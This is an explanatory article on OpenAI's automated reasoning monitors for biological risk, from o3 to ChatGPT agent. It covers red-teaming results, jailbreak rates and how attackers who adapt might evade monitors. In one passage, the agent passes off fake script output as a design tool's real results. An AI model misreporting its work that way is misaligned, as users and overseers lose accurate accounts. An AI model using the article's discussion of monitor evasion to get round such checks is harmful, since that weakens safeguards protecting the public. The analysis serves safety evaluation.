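# OpenAI's reasoning monitors for biological and chemical risk, from o3 to its agent products

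## Why OpenAI put automated monitors on biology questions

OpenAI runs automated monitors over conversations about biology and chemistry to block answers that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It released the first in April 2025 with the models o3 and o4-mini. In July 2025 it added a two-tier system for ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web for its user. Related monitors now cover its newer models, including GPT-6 Astra.

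The central part is what OpenAI calls a reasoning monitor, a separate language model that reasons about a conversation under a written safety policy and decides whether the user may see an answer. "Reasoning" here describes how the monitor itself works. The term doesn't specify whether the monitor also sees the main model's chain of thought, the long internal reasoning that models such as o3 produce before they answer. A different line of safety research uses monitors that do read this private reasoning, and OpenAI added tests of that kind to its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) a year after release. A system card is the safety report OpenAI publishes with a model or product.

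### Where refusals give way

The first line of defence in a chat product is the model itself. A language model learns biology from its general training text, and its developer then trains it further to decline certain requests. This works well on plain questions. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports a test of deep research, a tool released in February 2025 that ran on an early version of o3, browsing the web and writing long reports. OpenAI put detailed questions about creating biological threats to a version without the final safety training, which scored above 20% in every category. The released version refused, and scored 0% on all the steps that bear on physical success.

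The gap between those two scores is both an achievement and a problem. Refusal training changes a model's answers, but there is little reason to think it removes the underlying knowledge. Someone can therefore still get that knowledge with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

Some jailbreaks worked on deep research. OpenAI had commissioned red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and the testers got past some of the refusals in the categories they tried. On StrongReject, an academic collection of known jailbreaks, the released model stayed safe 93% of the time, compared with 99% for OpenAI's earlier model o1 and 89% for GPT-4o. It stayed safe in only half of a set of the hardest conversations from the red teaming of another model, o3-mini. OpenAI chose those conversations, which cover crime, self-harm and hateful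 content, because they had broken a model before, so the 50% figure doesn't estimate how often a weapons question would succeed. Still, a 7% failure rate on known jailbreaks is hard to accept if one success could matter a great deal.

Training the model to refuse more also has a drawback, because much of biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves legitimate research and weapons work. A model that refuses every borderline question will turn away students, clinicians and vaccine researchers, who presumably make up nearly everyone who asks.

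### The warning of February 2025

Monitoring biology questions was not urgent while the models could give an attacker little help. In the deep research system card, OpenAI said several of its biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected them to gain this ability in the near future, said it was putting more into safeguards, and urged others to prepare too, for instance by tightening physical security around materials.

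The tests behind the warning gave mixed results. On 350 multiple-choice questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, deep research scored 55% with browsing, and the version without the final safety training scored 62%. Both beat the average human baseline of 40%, but earlier models had already done so. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the best versions scored 28%, below the median of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates. Both tests used written questions, so they measured whether a model can give good advice, not what a novice could do with that advice in a laboratory. OpenAI concluded at the time that deep research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, which it rated as "medium" risk.

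### The High and Critical levels

The threshold that OpenAI expected to cross comes from its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding which safeguards a capability requires before release. Version 2 appeared on 15 April 2025, a day before o3 and o4-mini. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three areas, each with two levels: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

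A model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it can give "novices" meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The help must be counterfactual, meaning beyond what the person could have got with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The definition sets no numerical threshold for how many novices must succeed or how much more likely success must become, so whoever applies it has to use a good deal of judgment.

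A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents in the US Centers for Disease Control's most serious class. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

At the High level, OpenAI must protect the model with security controls that meet a set standard, and it must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing the model outside the company. At the Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and controls adequate for that level.

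OpenAI puts the evidence for a High model into a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. The internal Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside testers examine the safeguards if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available. OpenAI therefore evaluates its own work at nearly every step, which is one reason to read its published figures closely.

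Version 2 also changed the role of safeguards. Under the older framework, which still applied to deep research, OpenAI scored each model's risk after safety measures and could release only those rated "medium" or lower. One way to get such a score was to rerun the capability tests on the finished model. OpenAI now calls this approach flawed, because a model that refuses test questions will score badly even if a determined person could still extract the answers. Under version 2, it tests capability on a version of the model that rarely refuses, then assesses each safeguard separately. It can release a model rated High if the safeguards are adequate.

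This framework may soon be replaced. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its first Critical model, for cybersecurity rather than biology.

### What a second model adds

An appendix to the framework lists three claims OpenAI could use to argue that it has dealt with misuse. The first is robustness: users cannot get harmful help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks. The second is trust-based access, which limits the model to people unlikely to do harm. The third is usage monitoring. If the model does help with a harmful task, automated and human detection together can stop or catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. OpenAI offers these claims as examples rather than a checklist,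 and any one of them may be enough for a given path to harm.

A separate monitor has advantages over more refusal training. It can check the answer as well as the question, which helps because a harmful question is easier to disguise than an answer that would be useful to a weapon maker. It only has to detect risk, whereas the main model also has to be helpful. Unlike a refusal alone, a flag can also send the conversation to a human reviewer, who can check the account's other activity and close the account.

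The safety gained by adding a monitor depends on whether it fails on the same cases as the model's refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals fail on 5% of dangerous requests and the monitor misses 5% of dangerous answers. If the failures are independent, both layers fail on one dangerous request in 400. If they tend to fail on the same cases, the rate could be as high as one in 20, at which point the monitor adds no protection. Some overlap is to be expected because both layers are language models.

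Monitoring was already in use before 2025. The deep research card lists output classifiers, filters and monitoring among the existing measures for chemical and biological risk. In spring 2025, OpenAI added a monitor that works through a written policy before producing a decision.

### The image monitor that came first

OpenAI had tried a reasoning monitor on images a few weeks earlier. On 25 March 2025 it released image generation in GPT-4o, then its main chat model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes several layers of defence. First, the chat model can refuse to generate an image. If it doesn't refuse, text and image classifiers check the prompt and can block it. Once the image exists, further controls check it, including a "safety-focused reasoning monitor", a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies.

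In its launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI says it trained this monitor, a reasoning model, to work directly from safety specifications written by people. An ordinary classifier instead learns from labelled examples and returns a score. OpenAI says it also used the model during development to find ambiguities in its policies.

The addendum gives scores for the blocking layers with and without the chat model's refusals. On thousands of conversations from human red teaming, blocking alone kept the output within policy 95.5% of the time. Adding refusals raised this to 97.1% but lowered the share of permitted requests that the system carried out from 94.1% to 85.6%. On machine-written test conversations, adding refusals raised the share of output within policy from 96.9% to 97.5% and lowered the share of permitted requests carried out from 89.9% to 83.0%. On prompts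 meant to resemble everyday use, the refusals hardly changed either number.

At least for images, adding refusals to blocking improved safety slightly but turned away many more legitimate users. This supports relying more on the monitor, but the evidence is limited because the scores combine the monitor with simpler classifiers and the overall results don't include refusals alone. They therefore can't show how much a monitor adds to a model that already refuses, which would be the useful comparison for biology.

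OpenAI describes the biology monitor released with o3 and o4-mini as similar to the one in GPT-4o image generation. It has also kept using this kind of monitor for visual content, and describes the one in its video generator Sora 2 in nearly the same words. Moving from images to biology was a fairly big step, though, because most people can tell whether a single picture breaks a rule, while an exchange about laboratory work may run to many turns and it can take a specialist to see which part is dangerous.

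### Recall, precision and F1

OpenAI mostly uses three measures to report how well its biology monitors work. Suppose 10 out of 100 conversations are dangerous, and a monitor flags 12 of the 100.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Recall is the share of truly dangerous cases that the monitor catches: 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly dangerous: 8 of 12, or about 67%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

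F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 here is about 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a monitor needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. If it flagged all 100 conversations, its recall would be 100% and its precision 10%. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18.

Precision depends heavily on how rare dangerous conversations are. The same monitor catches 80% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 4 in every 90 harmless ones. In a million conversations of which 10 are dangerous, it would still catch 8, but it would also flag about 44,000 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to roughly 0.02%. Precision measured on a test set with many dangerous examples is therefore a very poor guide to precision in daily traffic.

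Recall doesn't have this problem because it is calculated only from dangerous conversations, but it does depend on which ones the testers collected. The 98.7% recall that OpenAI reported for its first biology monitor is the share of dangerous conversations the monitor caught in one particular collection.

### Attackers who reuse and attackers who learn

A collection of that kind stays the same while attackers change their methods. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that gets past the safeguards on many different harmful questions. It matters more than a trick that works once because making a weapon would raise a long series of questions, and an attacker without a reusable method would have to find a new way past the safeguards for each one. Testers who look for universal jailbreaks are trying to find out how much work it takes to defeat the safeguards as a whole. In the framework,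 OpenAI similarly suggests rating red teaming by success for a given amount of resources.

An adaptive attacker learns from each block and changes the next attempt. Human reviewers can watch for this pattern because repeated attempts leave a series of flagged conversations. Whether they step in soon enough depends on how many times the attacker is blocked before an attempt gets through.

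## The monitor released with o3 and o4-mini in April 2025

OpenAI deployed its first biology monitor with o3 and o4-mini, which it released on 16 April 2025. These were the first models it launched under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which didn't require a monitor because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had decided that neither model reached High in any of the three tracked areas. The framework also doesn't require a Safeguards Report for models below High. At launch, OpenAI described the monitor in two short paragraphs of the system card and three sentences of the launch post. The only performance figure in them was a recall of 98.7%.

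### How far below High the models were

OpenAI rated o3 and o4-mini below High, but its four biology tests suggest they were fairly close to that threshold. On long written questions about creating a biological threat, versions of both models without refusal training scored above 20% in every category, as deep research had. OpenAI noted that this test was reaching saturation, where it can no longer distinguish between strong models. Both models beat the average human score of 40% on the virology questions, but so did the older GPT-4o. On the faulty laboratory protocols, only o3 with browsing and without refusal training beat the median scientist's 42%, and no version reached the scientists' consensus score of 54%.

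The remaining test covered tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working in a field or trying a procedure themselves. OpenAI wrote the questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous agents in national security work, and never published them. Both models scored above 63%, the score of an 80th-percentile expert with a doctorate, but neither beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

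OpenAI again classified the models below High, as it had deep research, and repeated its February warning about novices. It described its scores as a lower bound because better prompting or longer runs might draw out more capability. A more cautious committee could plausibly have classified the models as High based on the same results. Adding the monitor anyway gave OpenAI some protection in case its classification was wrong.

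### What OpenAI disclosed about the monitor

In its launch post, OpenAI (2025) says that the biology monitor, like the one for GPT-4o images, works from written safety specifications. The post describes the monitor as flagging dangerous prompts, whereas the system card mentions only blocking responses. Both could be true if the monitor checks the prompt and then blocks the response. In its later card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes an image monitor that checks both the generator's input and the finished picture. That makes it plausible that the biology monitor also checked both prompts and responses, but OpenAI didn't confirm this for o3.

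OpenAI also didn't publish the policy the monitor applied, so outsiders can't tell which questions about pathogens it treated as legitimate and which as dangerous. It didn't name the model behind the monitor or give its size. Nor did it explain whether the monitor read o3's chain of thought, or whether the user had to wait for its decision before seeing any of the answer. If the user didn't have to wait, they could read part of a dangerous answer before the monitor stopped it.

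Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) added that the company ran such detection on every product that offered its frontier models, and that a block could lead to automated review and, when needed, human review.

The two models were already fairly good at refusing harmful requests without the monitor. OpenAI had rebuilt their safety training data and added new refusal examples on biological threats. On StrongReject, a collection of known jailbreaks, o3 responded safely 97% of the time and o4-mini 96%, compared with 93% for deep research. On jailbreaks that OpenAI had gathered from human testers, o3 scored 100% and o4-mini 99%. Both collections cover many kinds of harm, so these results are only weak evidence of how the models handle biological requests in particular.

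OpenAI also filtered harmful material out of the training data and was developing separate classifiers to find high-risk biological prompts. It intended to use those classifiers for account-level enforcement, which means reviewing, banning or reporting users rather than blocking individual answers.

The safeguards received little outside scrutiny. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, early access to the models and to "an early version of the safeguards". OpenAI didn't specify whether that version included the monitor, and the system card contains no findings from the institute's work.

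### The test on 309 conversations

OpenAI tested the monitor on conversations from a red-teaming campaign on biological risk. The testers worked for about 1,000 hours and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated the monitor's blocking logic on those conversations to see which ones it would have stopped. The monitor would have blocked 305 of them (98.7%) and missed 4.

How to interpret the recall figure depends on which version of the model the testers used, and OpenAI didn't identify it. If it was the version meant for release, all 309 conversations had already got past the model's refusals. The recall would then show how often the monitor catches what refusals miss, which is the number needed to judge whether a second layer helps. If it was a version without refusal training, many of the conversations could be plain requests that the released model would have refused, and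 the result would be less impressive. Two details weakly suggest it was the release version. The testers needed more than three hours for each unsafe conversation, which seems slow for a model that rarely refuses, and OpenAI called the set "challenging".

The testers themselves applied the label "unsafe", and OpenAI did not define it or mention a second reviewer checking the labels. Recall counts a conversation that reveals one mildly sensitive fact the same as one that gives a novice instructions for a whole stage of the work, so the 4 misses could be borderline cases or the worst of the 309. If the misses were unrelated, they would suggest a small, scattered error rate, but if one technique produced all four, someone who reused it might get past the monitor nearly every time. OpenAI could have resolved much of this uncertainty by briefly describing the misses without revealing the methods.

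It is also unclear how early the monitor must flag a conversation for the test to count it as a success. Someone might collect useful material over ten turns and trigger the monitor only on the eleventh. A test that scores whole conversations could count this as a success, even though the user would already have read the first ten answers.

OpenAI didn't report whether it kept the 309 conversations separate from the data it used to develop the monitor. If it adjusted the monitor's policy or threshold using those conversations, recall would be higher on them than on new ones. The technology blog Nerds Chalk, in *OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini Models Achieve 98.7% Success Rate*, claims that the red teaming helped train the system. OpenAI's account neither supports this claim nor rules it out.

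### How much 305 out of 309 can show

With only 309 cases, even a perfectly designed test would leave some uncertainty. OpenAI published no margin of error, but the exact 95% confidence interval for 305 successes out of 309 is roughly 96.7% to 99.6%. A monitor with recall at the lower limit would do this well or better only 2.5% of the time, and one with recall at the upper limit would do this badly or worse equally rarely.

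The range covers very different levels of protection, and the test can't distinguish between them. At the upper limit, the monitor misses about one dangerous conversation in 280, and at the lower limit, about one in 30.

The calculation also assumes that the 309 conversations are independent, which they probably aren't. A tester who finds an approach that works will tend to use it again on the next question, and testers on the same campaign may share what they learn. If, for illustration, the conversations held only as much information as 77 independent ones with one miss, the recall would still be 98.7%, but the interval would run from about 93% to almost 100%. OpenAI didn't report how many testers took part or how the conversations were spread among them, so the proper correction can't be calculated.

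Such an interval also covers only chance variation among similar conversations, so it gives no information about users who write in other languages, have more expertise than the testers, or try methods that nobody on the campaign thought of.

In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), published two months after the release, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that neither 99% accuracy nor "one in 100,000 performance" would be sufficient for such detection. He said OpenAI needed something "like, near perfection", and that human monitoring and enforcement must quickly find whatever the automated systems miss.

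A test of this size could not have shown that the monitor was nearly perfect. If a monitor misses none of n independent cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Even a perfect score on 309 conversations would have shown only that the monitor missed fewer than about 1%. To show a miss rate below one in 100,000, OpenAI would have needed the monitor to catch every one of around 300,000 dangerous conversations. Producing that many at the pace of this campaign would take roughly a million hours of red teaming, so hand-made test sets can't establish near perfection.

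### The missing false-alarm rate

OpenAI did not report the monitor's precision or estimate how often it blocked harmless conversations, so the 98.7% figure is hard to judge. It might come from a monitor that distinguishes dangerous biology from ordinary biology very well, or from one that blocks most detailed questions about pathogens.

The 309 conversations couldn't be used to measure how often the monitor flags harmless ones, since the testers had judged all of them unsafe. OpenAI would have needed a separate set of harmless conversations, ideally from the students, clinicians and researchers whose questions most resemble unsafe ones.

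An image generation test in the same system card shows why this matters. OpenAI ran its full image safeguards on adversarial prompts written by people. With o3 deciding which requests to pass to the image tool, the system avoided unsafe output 98% of the time, compared with 96% with GPT-4o in that role. But it carried out only 55% of the permitted requests, compared with 86% with GPT-4o. The extra refusals came from o3 rather than the monitor, so the result doesn't show that reasoning monitors block too much. It does show that a system can score well on safety while refusing many legitimate requests. OpenAI published both figures for images but only the safety figure for biology.

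### Testers who weren't being blocked

OpenAI acknowledged that the test "does not simulate adaptive attacks" and said it relied on additional human monitoring for those.

The word "simulated" suggests how this limitation arose. If the monitor had been running while the testers worked, OpenAI could have counted the blocks instead of reconstructing them afterwards, so the testers were probably not blocked at the time. OpenAI didn't describe the setup, but this inference fits the caveat.

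If this is right, the testers were trying to get past the model's refusals and had no reason to try to evade the monitor, which they may not have known existed. None of them rephrased a question because the monitor had blocked it, or learned from repeated blocks which subjects triggered it. The 309 conversations are then a sample of what people write when only the model's refusals can stop them. After release, anyone the monitor blocked would have noticed, and a determined person would have changed something and tried again.

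The recall is still informative about people who make one attempt and give up, and about people who reuse a jailbreak found elsewhere, provided it resembles those in the set. It does not measure the chance that a persistent attacker eventually gets through, and OpenAI published no figure for that. OpenAI also gave no details of the human monitoring that was supposed to cover this gap, such as how many reviewers there were or how quickly they acted.

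### How "98.7%" changed in the retelling

The figure was soon quoted without most of its conditions, first by OpenAI, which wrote in the launch post that the monitor "successfully flagged ~99% of conversations in our human red‑teaming campaign". The sentence omits the word "unsafe" and the caveat about adaptive attacks. Taken literally, it describes a monitor that flags nearly every conversation a red teamer has, including failed attempts and harmless ones, which is presumably not what OpenAI meant.

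Other outlets reported the figure as a share of prompts rather than conversations. According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, a news item on a digital policy site, the monitor "successfully blocked 98.7% of risky prompts" in simulated tests. CADE also kept the warning about users who try again with different wording. Nerds Chalk made a broader claim, that the monitor "blocks 98.7% of biorisk-related prompts".

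These claims differ from OpenAI's, partly because a conversation can contain many prompts. Suppose each unsafe conversation contains ten dangerous prompts, the monitor judges each one independently, and a single flag counts as catching the conversation. A monitor that caught only 35% of the prompts would then catch 98.7% of the conversations. The real monitor may have caught a much larger share of individual prompts, but the published result doesn't show whether it did.

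The larger change is to the set of prompts that the percentage describes. OpenAI's 309 conversations were ones that testers had judged unsafe. "Risky prompts" would also include dangerous questions that the model refused, and the testers may have asked many of those. "Biorisk-related prompts" is broader still, since it would include a public health student's question about the history of arms control. A monitor that blocked 98.7% of such questions would stop nearly all the people with good reasons to ask them from getting answers.

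In a retrospective simulation, the monitor would have caught 305 of 309 conversations that testers had flagged as unsafe, or 98.7%. Retellings that shorten this to "the monitor blocks 98.7% of risky prompts" may lead readers to conclude that 1.3% of dangerous questions get a harmful answer. That figure could be too high, because the model itself refuses many such questions, or far too low for an attacker who keeps trying.

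OpenAI's web copy of the system card is misdated 1 March 2024, more than a year before the release. OpenAI added chain-of-thought tests to that copy on 24 April 2026, but they do not affect the biology result. The passage on the 309 conversations is the same in both versions, with no later figure for the monitor's precision or its performance against attackers who adapt. OpenAI has since withdrawn o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT.

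## How the two monitors around ChatGPT agent work

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, three months after o3. The agent was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry, so the Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards before release. The monitor had been optional for o3, but for the agent it became part of OpenAI's case that the product was safe enough to release. OpenAI also disclosed much more about how the monitor worked than it had for o3. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the attackers OpenAI had in mind, the categories the monitor sorts answers into, and the points in a conversation at which it checks.

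### What the agent could do that o3 could not

The agent runs on a model from the same family as o3. According to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, o3 could already search the web, analyse files with Python and generate images, combining these tools as it reasoned. The agent's main addition was its own virtual computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) lists a visual browser that can click and type on ordinary web pages, a text browser for simpler reading, a terminal for running code, and connectors to services such as Gmail and GitHub. The tools share one machine, so the agent can download a file, process it in the terminal and inspect the result in the browser. A user can also log in to a website and let the agent carry on from there.

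OpenAI limited some of these powers. At launch, the terminal could fetch little from the internet beyond images and certain datasets, and the agent had to ask before buying something or sending an email. Those limits mostly protect the user from mistakes and malicious web pages. For biological risk, the agent's improved research ability was probably the bigger change. It scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of locating hard-to-find information online, 17.4 percentage points above deep research. Much of the technical knowledge a weapon maker needs is scattered across obscure publications, so better searching could help them even if the model knew no more biology than o3.

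### High without definitive evidence

OpenAI's own biology tests showed only small gains. Without refusal training, the agent scored no higher than earlier models on the virology questions. It scored highest on the faulty laboratory protocols, but still fell short of the median scientist's 42%. OpenAI had done more to stop browsing models from finding that test's answers online, which lowered o3's score from 43% to below the median. On the tacit-knowledge questions, all the models again beat the 80th-percentile expert but not the experts' consensus.

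OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already on the cusp of High, and that several seemingly minor improvements could together push a model over the threshold. It acknowledged that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, quotes Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defending this decision. Barak said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could be sure it would enable a novice. He added that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. An agent without safeguards could supply some of the missing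 knowledge, but reading its advice doesn't replace laboratory practice.

The clearest sign of new capability came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models. Eight of its staff tried a version of the agent without refusal training and found it about as good as o3 on most tasks, but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. On ten very hard biology questions of this kind, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours the agent. But it had picked 15 hard virology questions in much the same way, and the agent failed those just as o3 had. So selection alone probably doesn't explain the gain, although ten questions are too few to measure its size.

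The agent's results on other parts of SecureBio's assessment were mixed. It partly succeeded at a simulated task on acquiring a pathogen and got past an error that had stopped earlier models. On another task, it couldn't run a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's real results. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in SecureBio's *2025 in Review* that how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk "remains an open question".

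OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that didn't refuse requests. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because they already have laboratory experience and judgment. Less experienced users would still lack practical skill, and some of the agent's errors could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who kept going despite these problems.

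The evidence was therefore stronger for people with some training than for the novices in OpenAI's definition of High. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests and that OpenAI had never explained why o3 didn't give meaningful help. The post adds that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's consistency, but it isn't a reason to rate the agent lower, because if o3 might already have been High, the agent needed strong safeguards at least as much. The post calls these safeguards "load-bearing" because OpenAI was now relying on them rather than on the model's lack of dangerous ability.

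### The attackers OpenAI planned for

OpenAI had announced most of its approach a month earlier, in its June 2025 post on biology. It wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach High and thought it unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It had used what it learned from o3's early safeguards to improve its automated detection and fix problems in human review.

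OpenAI worked with outside specialists in biosecurity and virology on a threat model for the agent, an account of who might misuse it and how. The threat model has two pathways. In the first, the agent helps a novice acquire or create a known biological threat and use it, which matches the framework's definition of High. In the second, it helps an expert create, modify and use a known threat. The specialists raised this second pathway. Neither High nor Critical quite covers it, because High concerns novices and Critical mostly concerns new threats or work without human intervention. Experts from another organisation, Signature Science, separately tested whether the agent could help with new threats and rated none of their sessions Critical.

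OpenAI and its advisers then mapped the stages through which someone might obtain or modify a known respiratory virus and turn it into a weapon, and listed dozens of techniques involved. They called a step critical if attackers could not skip it, different kinds of attacker would commonly face it, and AI would play a central part in completing it. Refusing to help with a critical step could stop or badly delay a project, even if the system had answered earlier questions. Semi-critical steps are also common, and AI could help with them, but some attackers could skip them.

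OpenAI concluded that an attacker would need to question the model persistently over weeks or months, and much of the design depends on this assumption. Such a long campaign gives OpenAI many chances to notice the attacker's account. The need for one is also why OpenAI concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks.

The timescale of weeks or months comes from a model of an attack, not from a record of attackers, and OpenAI says its main effort goes into blocking dangerous content, with bans as an additional measure. Teran's article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, goes too far when it says that OpenAI "discovered" the timescale and that the company looks for patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every dangerous question.

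The agent's own abilities also give some reason to doubt the assumption. The seven experts thought the agent might compress days of research into minutes. Two SecureBio virologists, who spent about ten hours testing it, could combine background reading, experimental design and practical advice in a single interaction more effectively than with earlier models. Laboratory work would still take time and produce new problems to ask about, so a campaign would probably still last a while, but it could consist of fewer, denser exchanges, which would leave fewer chances to detect it. OpenAI says it will revisit its assumptions as technology and politics change.

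### Three categories of biology

From the threat model, OpenAI derived a taxonomy of biological content. It used the same taxonomy to train the agent, to build the monitors and to find accounts for human review. These are the parts it describes as most important:

| Category | What it covers | What OpenAI trained the agent to do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that belongs to real weapons work and is unlikely to have any legitimate use | Refuse |
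| High-risk dual use | Help that makes a real difference to designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent | Give no detailed, actionable help |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations that would not directly enable someone to run experiments, do computational research or obtain materials | Answer at a general level |

Teran compares the three categories (weaponization, high-risk dual use and low-risk dual use) to red, yellow and green traffic lights, but two different tests separate them. Weaponization differs from high-risk dual use mainly in whether the help has a plausible legitimate purpose. High-risk and low-risk dual use differ in how much a reader could do with the answer, so the same subject can fall into either category depending on how detailed the answer is. Good intentions don't move an answer from high to low risk, and OpenAI states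 that the high-risk category can include work on vaccines and treatments.

This follows the approach OpenAI had announced in June, when it said that its default for the general public would "intentionally err on the side of caution". The agent would offer insights useful to experts but leave out details a novice would need. This works only if experts can fill in those details themselves, but a researcher stuck on a practical problem may need the details the agent withholds. OpenAI was building a trusted access programme for vetted researchers in that position.

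All of this concerns biology, although OpenAI also treated the agent as High in chemistry. OpenAI prioritizes biology in its capability tests because a biological attack could do more harm. The system card doesn't describe a chemical taxonomy or a classifier for chemistry questions, so outsiders can't tell how much the two monitors protect against chemical weapons.

### From question to answer

OpenAI calls the monitors a "two tiered system". Both tiers sit outside the agent, and the system covers all of the agent's traffic rather than a sample. It works at several points in every turn, a turn being one user message together with the work and reply that follow. A typical turn runs roughly like this:

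1. The user sends a message. A topical classifier, a small, fast model, decides only whether the content concerns biology. If it doesn't, the biology check on that message ends.
2. If the message does concern biology, the classifier passes it to the reasoning monitor, which examines it under the taxonomy.
3. The agent starts work or declines, according to its training. If it uses outside tools, such as the browser, the system scans those tool calls as well.
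4. The agent produces its final output, which goes through the same two tiers. The reasoning monitor decides which category the response belongs to, if any, and the system shows or blocks it accordingly.

OpenAI doesn't list which categories it blocks. In its tests, however, the monitor had to distinguish weaponization and dual-use content that gives real help from all other biology content. OpenAI therefore presumably blocks high-risk dual-use content and shows low-risk dual-use content.

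*OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, a Transformer newsletter report from launch week, describes the system as sending biology prompts for closer scrutiny before the agent generates an answer. It omits the later checks, which can catch a dangerous answer to a question that seemed harmless.

OpenAI scans ChatGPT agent's tool calls, which it did not report doing for o3. An agent needs this scan because much of its work happens between the question and the answer. OpenAI doesn't say whether the scan covers only the agent's instructions to a tool or also the web pages and files that come back, or whether a flagged tool call stops the whole task.

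OpenAI is also unclear on whether the monitor reads the agent's private reasoning. Its description of the system mentions only user messages, tool calls and final output. But elsewhere in the system card, when discussing tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, OpenAI says the safeguards rely heavily on monitoring during reasoning and tool use. It calls this more robust than checking only the output, because a monitor can then take account of what the agent intends. The simplest way to reconcile the two descriptions is that the monitor, or some related safeguard, sees part of the reasoning, but OpenAI doesn't confirm this.

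### Two questions on their way through

Suppose a user asks the agent why people need a new flu vaccine each year. The topical classifier should flag the question as biology and pass it to the reasoning monitor. The monitor classifies it as a request for a general explanation, which is low-risk at most, so the agent goes ahead. The agent looks up a few public health pages, and the system scans its tool calls. The final answer describes how flu viruses change and how health agencies choose the vaccine strains. Because the answer is also about biology, the monitor checks it, finds nothing that would help someone run an experiment, and the user sees it. The user probably notices nothing except perhaps a short delay.

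Suppose a doctoral student in a vaccine laboratory asks the agent to read recent papers on growing a particular virus and work out why her cultures keep failing. Her purpose is legitimate, but growing a virus is one of the activities named in the high-risk category. The outcome depends on how much detail the agent gives. If it behaves as trained, it will discuss common causes in general terms, and the monitor can class the answer as low-risk and show it to her. If it instead writes her a corrected procedure, the monitor should class the answer as high-risk dual use and block it.

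The monitor could wrongly block the general answer and waste this student's afternoon, or wrongly let the detailed one through. Letting the detailed answer through wouldn't hurt anyone in her case, but the monitor can't verify that she is a student, and someone with worse intentions could send the same message. The system might also block her first message before the agent has done anything. OpenAI says the monitors block unsafe prompts as well as unsafe answers, but it defines the categories by the help given and doesn't explain how they apply to a question that nobody has answered yet.

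### Why a cheap filter comes first

The topical classifier has an easier job than the reasoning monitor. A small model can usually recognise biology from the words alone. Judging whether an answer would help someone grow a virus requires reading the details carefully and in context, so the monitor uses a reasoning model, which takes more time and computing power.

Suppose, for illustration, that the reasoning monitor uses 100 times as much compute per message as the classifier, and that the classifier passes on 3% of messages. Running the reasoning monitor on 1,000 messages would take as much compute as 100,000 classifier checks. Running the classifier first would take 1,000 checks, plus the equivalent of 3,000 more for the 30 messages it passes on, or 4% as much compute. Users with ordinary requests, such as booking a hotel, also don't have to wait for the reasoning monitor.

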